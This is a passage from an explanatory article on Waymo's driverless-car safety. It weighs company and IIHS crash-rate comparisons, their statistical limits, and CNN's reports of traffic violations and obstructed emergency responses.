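*A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* had already criticised this pattern. In it, Koopman argues that with school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo kept operating after a quick fix that it said had dealt with the problem, and further incidents followed. He thinks a company that put safety first would have investigated after the first closed-ramp incident in April and considered pausing operations. Waymo calls its recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology. Statistically, a few days without an incident after a repair are almost no evidence that it worked, which supports part of Koopman's criticism.

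### Waymo's crash record

Crashes of all kinds are common enough that self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers within a few years. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, with 68.6 million in Phoenix, 53.5 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 37.9 million in Los Angeles and 10.7 million in Austin. The company divides its number of crashes by those miles and compares the rate with a benchmark for human drivers.

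In its June 2026 update, Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers do. It also claims 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, 84% fewer that injure cyclists, and 84% fewer that injure motorcyclists. Scripps News reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or worse.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. This means the company doesn't decide who was to blame, and the count includes crashes in which its car's odd behaviour led someone else to make a mistake. The count also includes crashes that the car could do nothing about. The Los Angeles Times describes one in San Francisco in which at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo collided and a person died, although the Waymo wasn't responsible.

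The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag went off, but not merely because someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

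Of 736 crashes, about 22% met this test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. The cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the corresponding rate for human drivers as 4.06.

reduction = 1 − 1.28 ÷ 4.06 ≈ 68%

IIHS found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The overall result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

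With only 64 crashes, chance could move the overall reduction to anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The size of the reduction also depends on which crashes the researchers judged reportable. If they had counted 50% more, the reduction would still have been about 53%, so a few borderline decisions would not change the finding that Waymo's cars crashed less often.

IIHS did its own analysis, but it relied on the companies' crash reports and on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. No other company discloses its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

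The benchmark also includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so a car can beat that average without driving as well as the "careful and competent" driver in British law. Waymo launched its freeway service in 2025, after the period that IIHS studied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The 68% figure therefore doesn't measure how safely the cars handle freeway construction zones.

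Another independent review, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, examined the causes of 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them. This is consistent with a low crash rate, but a review of crashes cannot show how many the cars avoided.

Koopman calls Waymo's claims overstated and expects it to be years before anyone knows the net effect on safety at scale. He is right that the effect on deaths will take years to establish. If human drivers on the same streets were in a fatal crash once every 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would average 1.7 such crashes in 170.7 million miles, and would have none about 18% of the time. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because there are far more cases.

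### Few crashes and many violations

In June 2026, CNN published an analysis of hundreds of incidents in which driverless taxis had allegedly driven dangerously or obstructed others. According to Scripps News, the cars ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic and active crime scenes, ignored emergency road closures, and came within inches of pedestrians who were crossing lawfully. SFist (2026) reports that CNN drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos on social media. Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

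These incidents are compatible with Waymo's crash record, because most violations don't end in a crash. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles in a year, breaks a serious traffic rule once every 500,000 miles, and 1% of those violations end in a crash. The fleet would commit 200 violations, two of which would end in crashes. At the rates in the IIHS comparison, it would have 128 crashes in total, while human drivers would have 406 over the same distance. Preventing all 200 violations would reduce the fleet's total only to 126.

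CNN's review of about 1,200 crashes that Waymo reported between January 2025 and April 2026 had similar results, according to a Spanish-language summary on the news aggregator Headtopics. In most of the crashes, the Waymo car did not seem to be at fault, and none of those in which it did seem at fault caused an injury classed as serious.

Crash counts leave out some of the harm self-driving cars cause. Officials in Austin told CNN that Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March, and San Francisco officials said that police often have to help with stalled cars. If a driverless car delays an ambulance, a patient may die even though there was no collision. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, told CNN that these cars replace one set of transport problems with another.

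A crash comparison is also a poor guide to individual rules. Driverless cars avoid the crashes that drunk or sleeping drivers cause, and this benefit could outweigh many crashes caused by a faulty rule. If a new release doubled the number of violations in the example, the fleet's total would rise from 128 crashes to 130, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. To detect a faulty rule, a company has to count how often its cars break that rule.

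CNN's collection cannot be used to calculate that rate either. It includes only incidents that somebody complained about, filmed or recorded, so it misses any that nobody noticed. People may also be quicker to film a driverless car running a red light than a human driver doing the same. Without the number of violations per mile for both, nobody can tell which breaks the rules more often. A bill in Arizona would have provided some of the missing data by making companies report near misses to regulators, but it failed.
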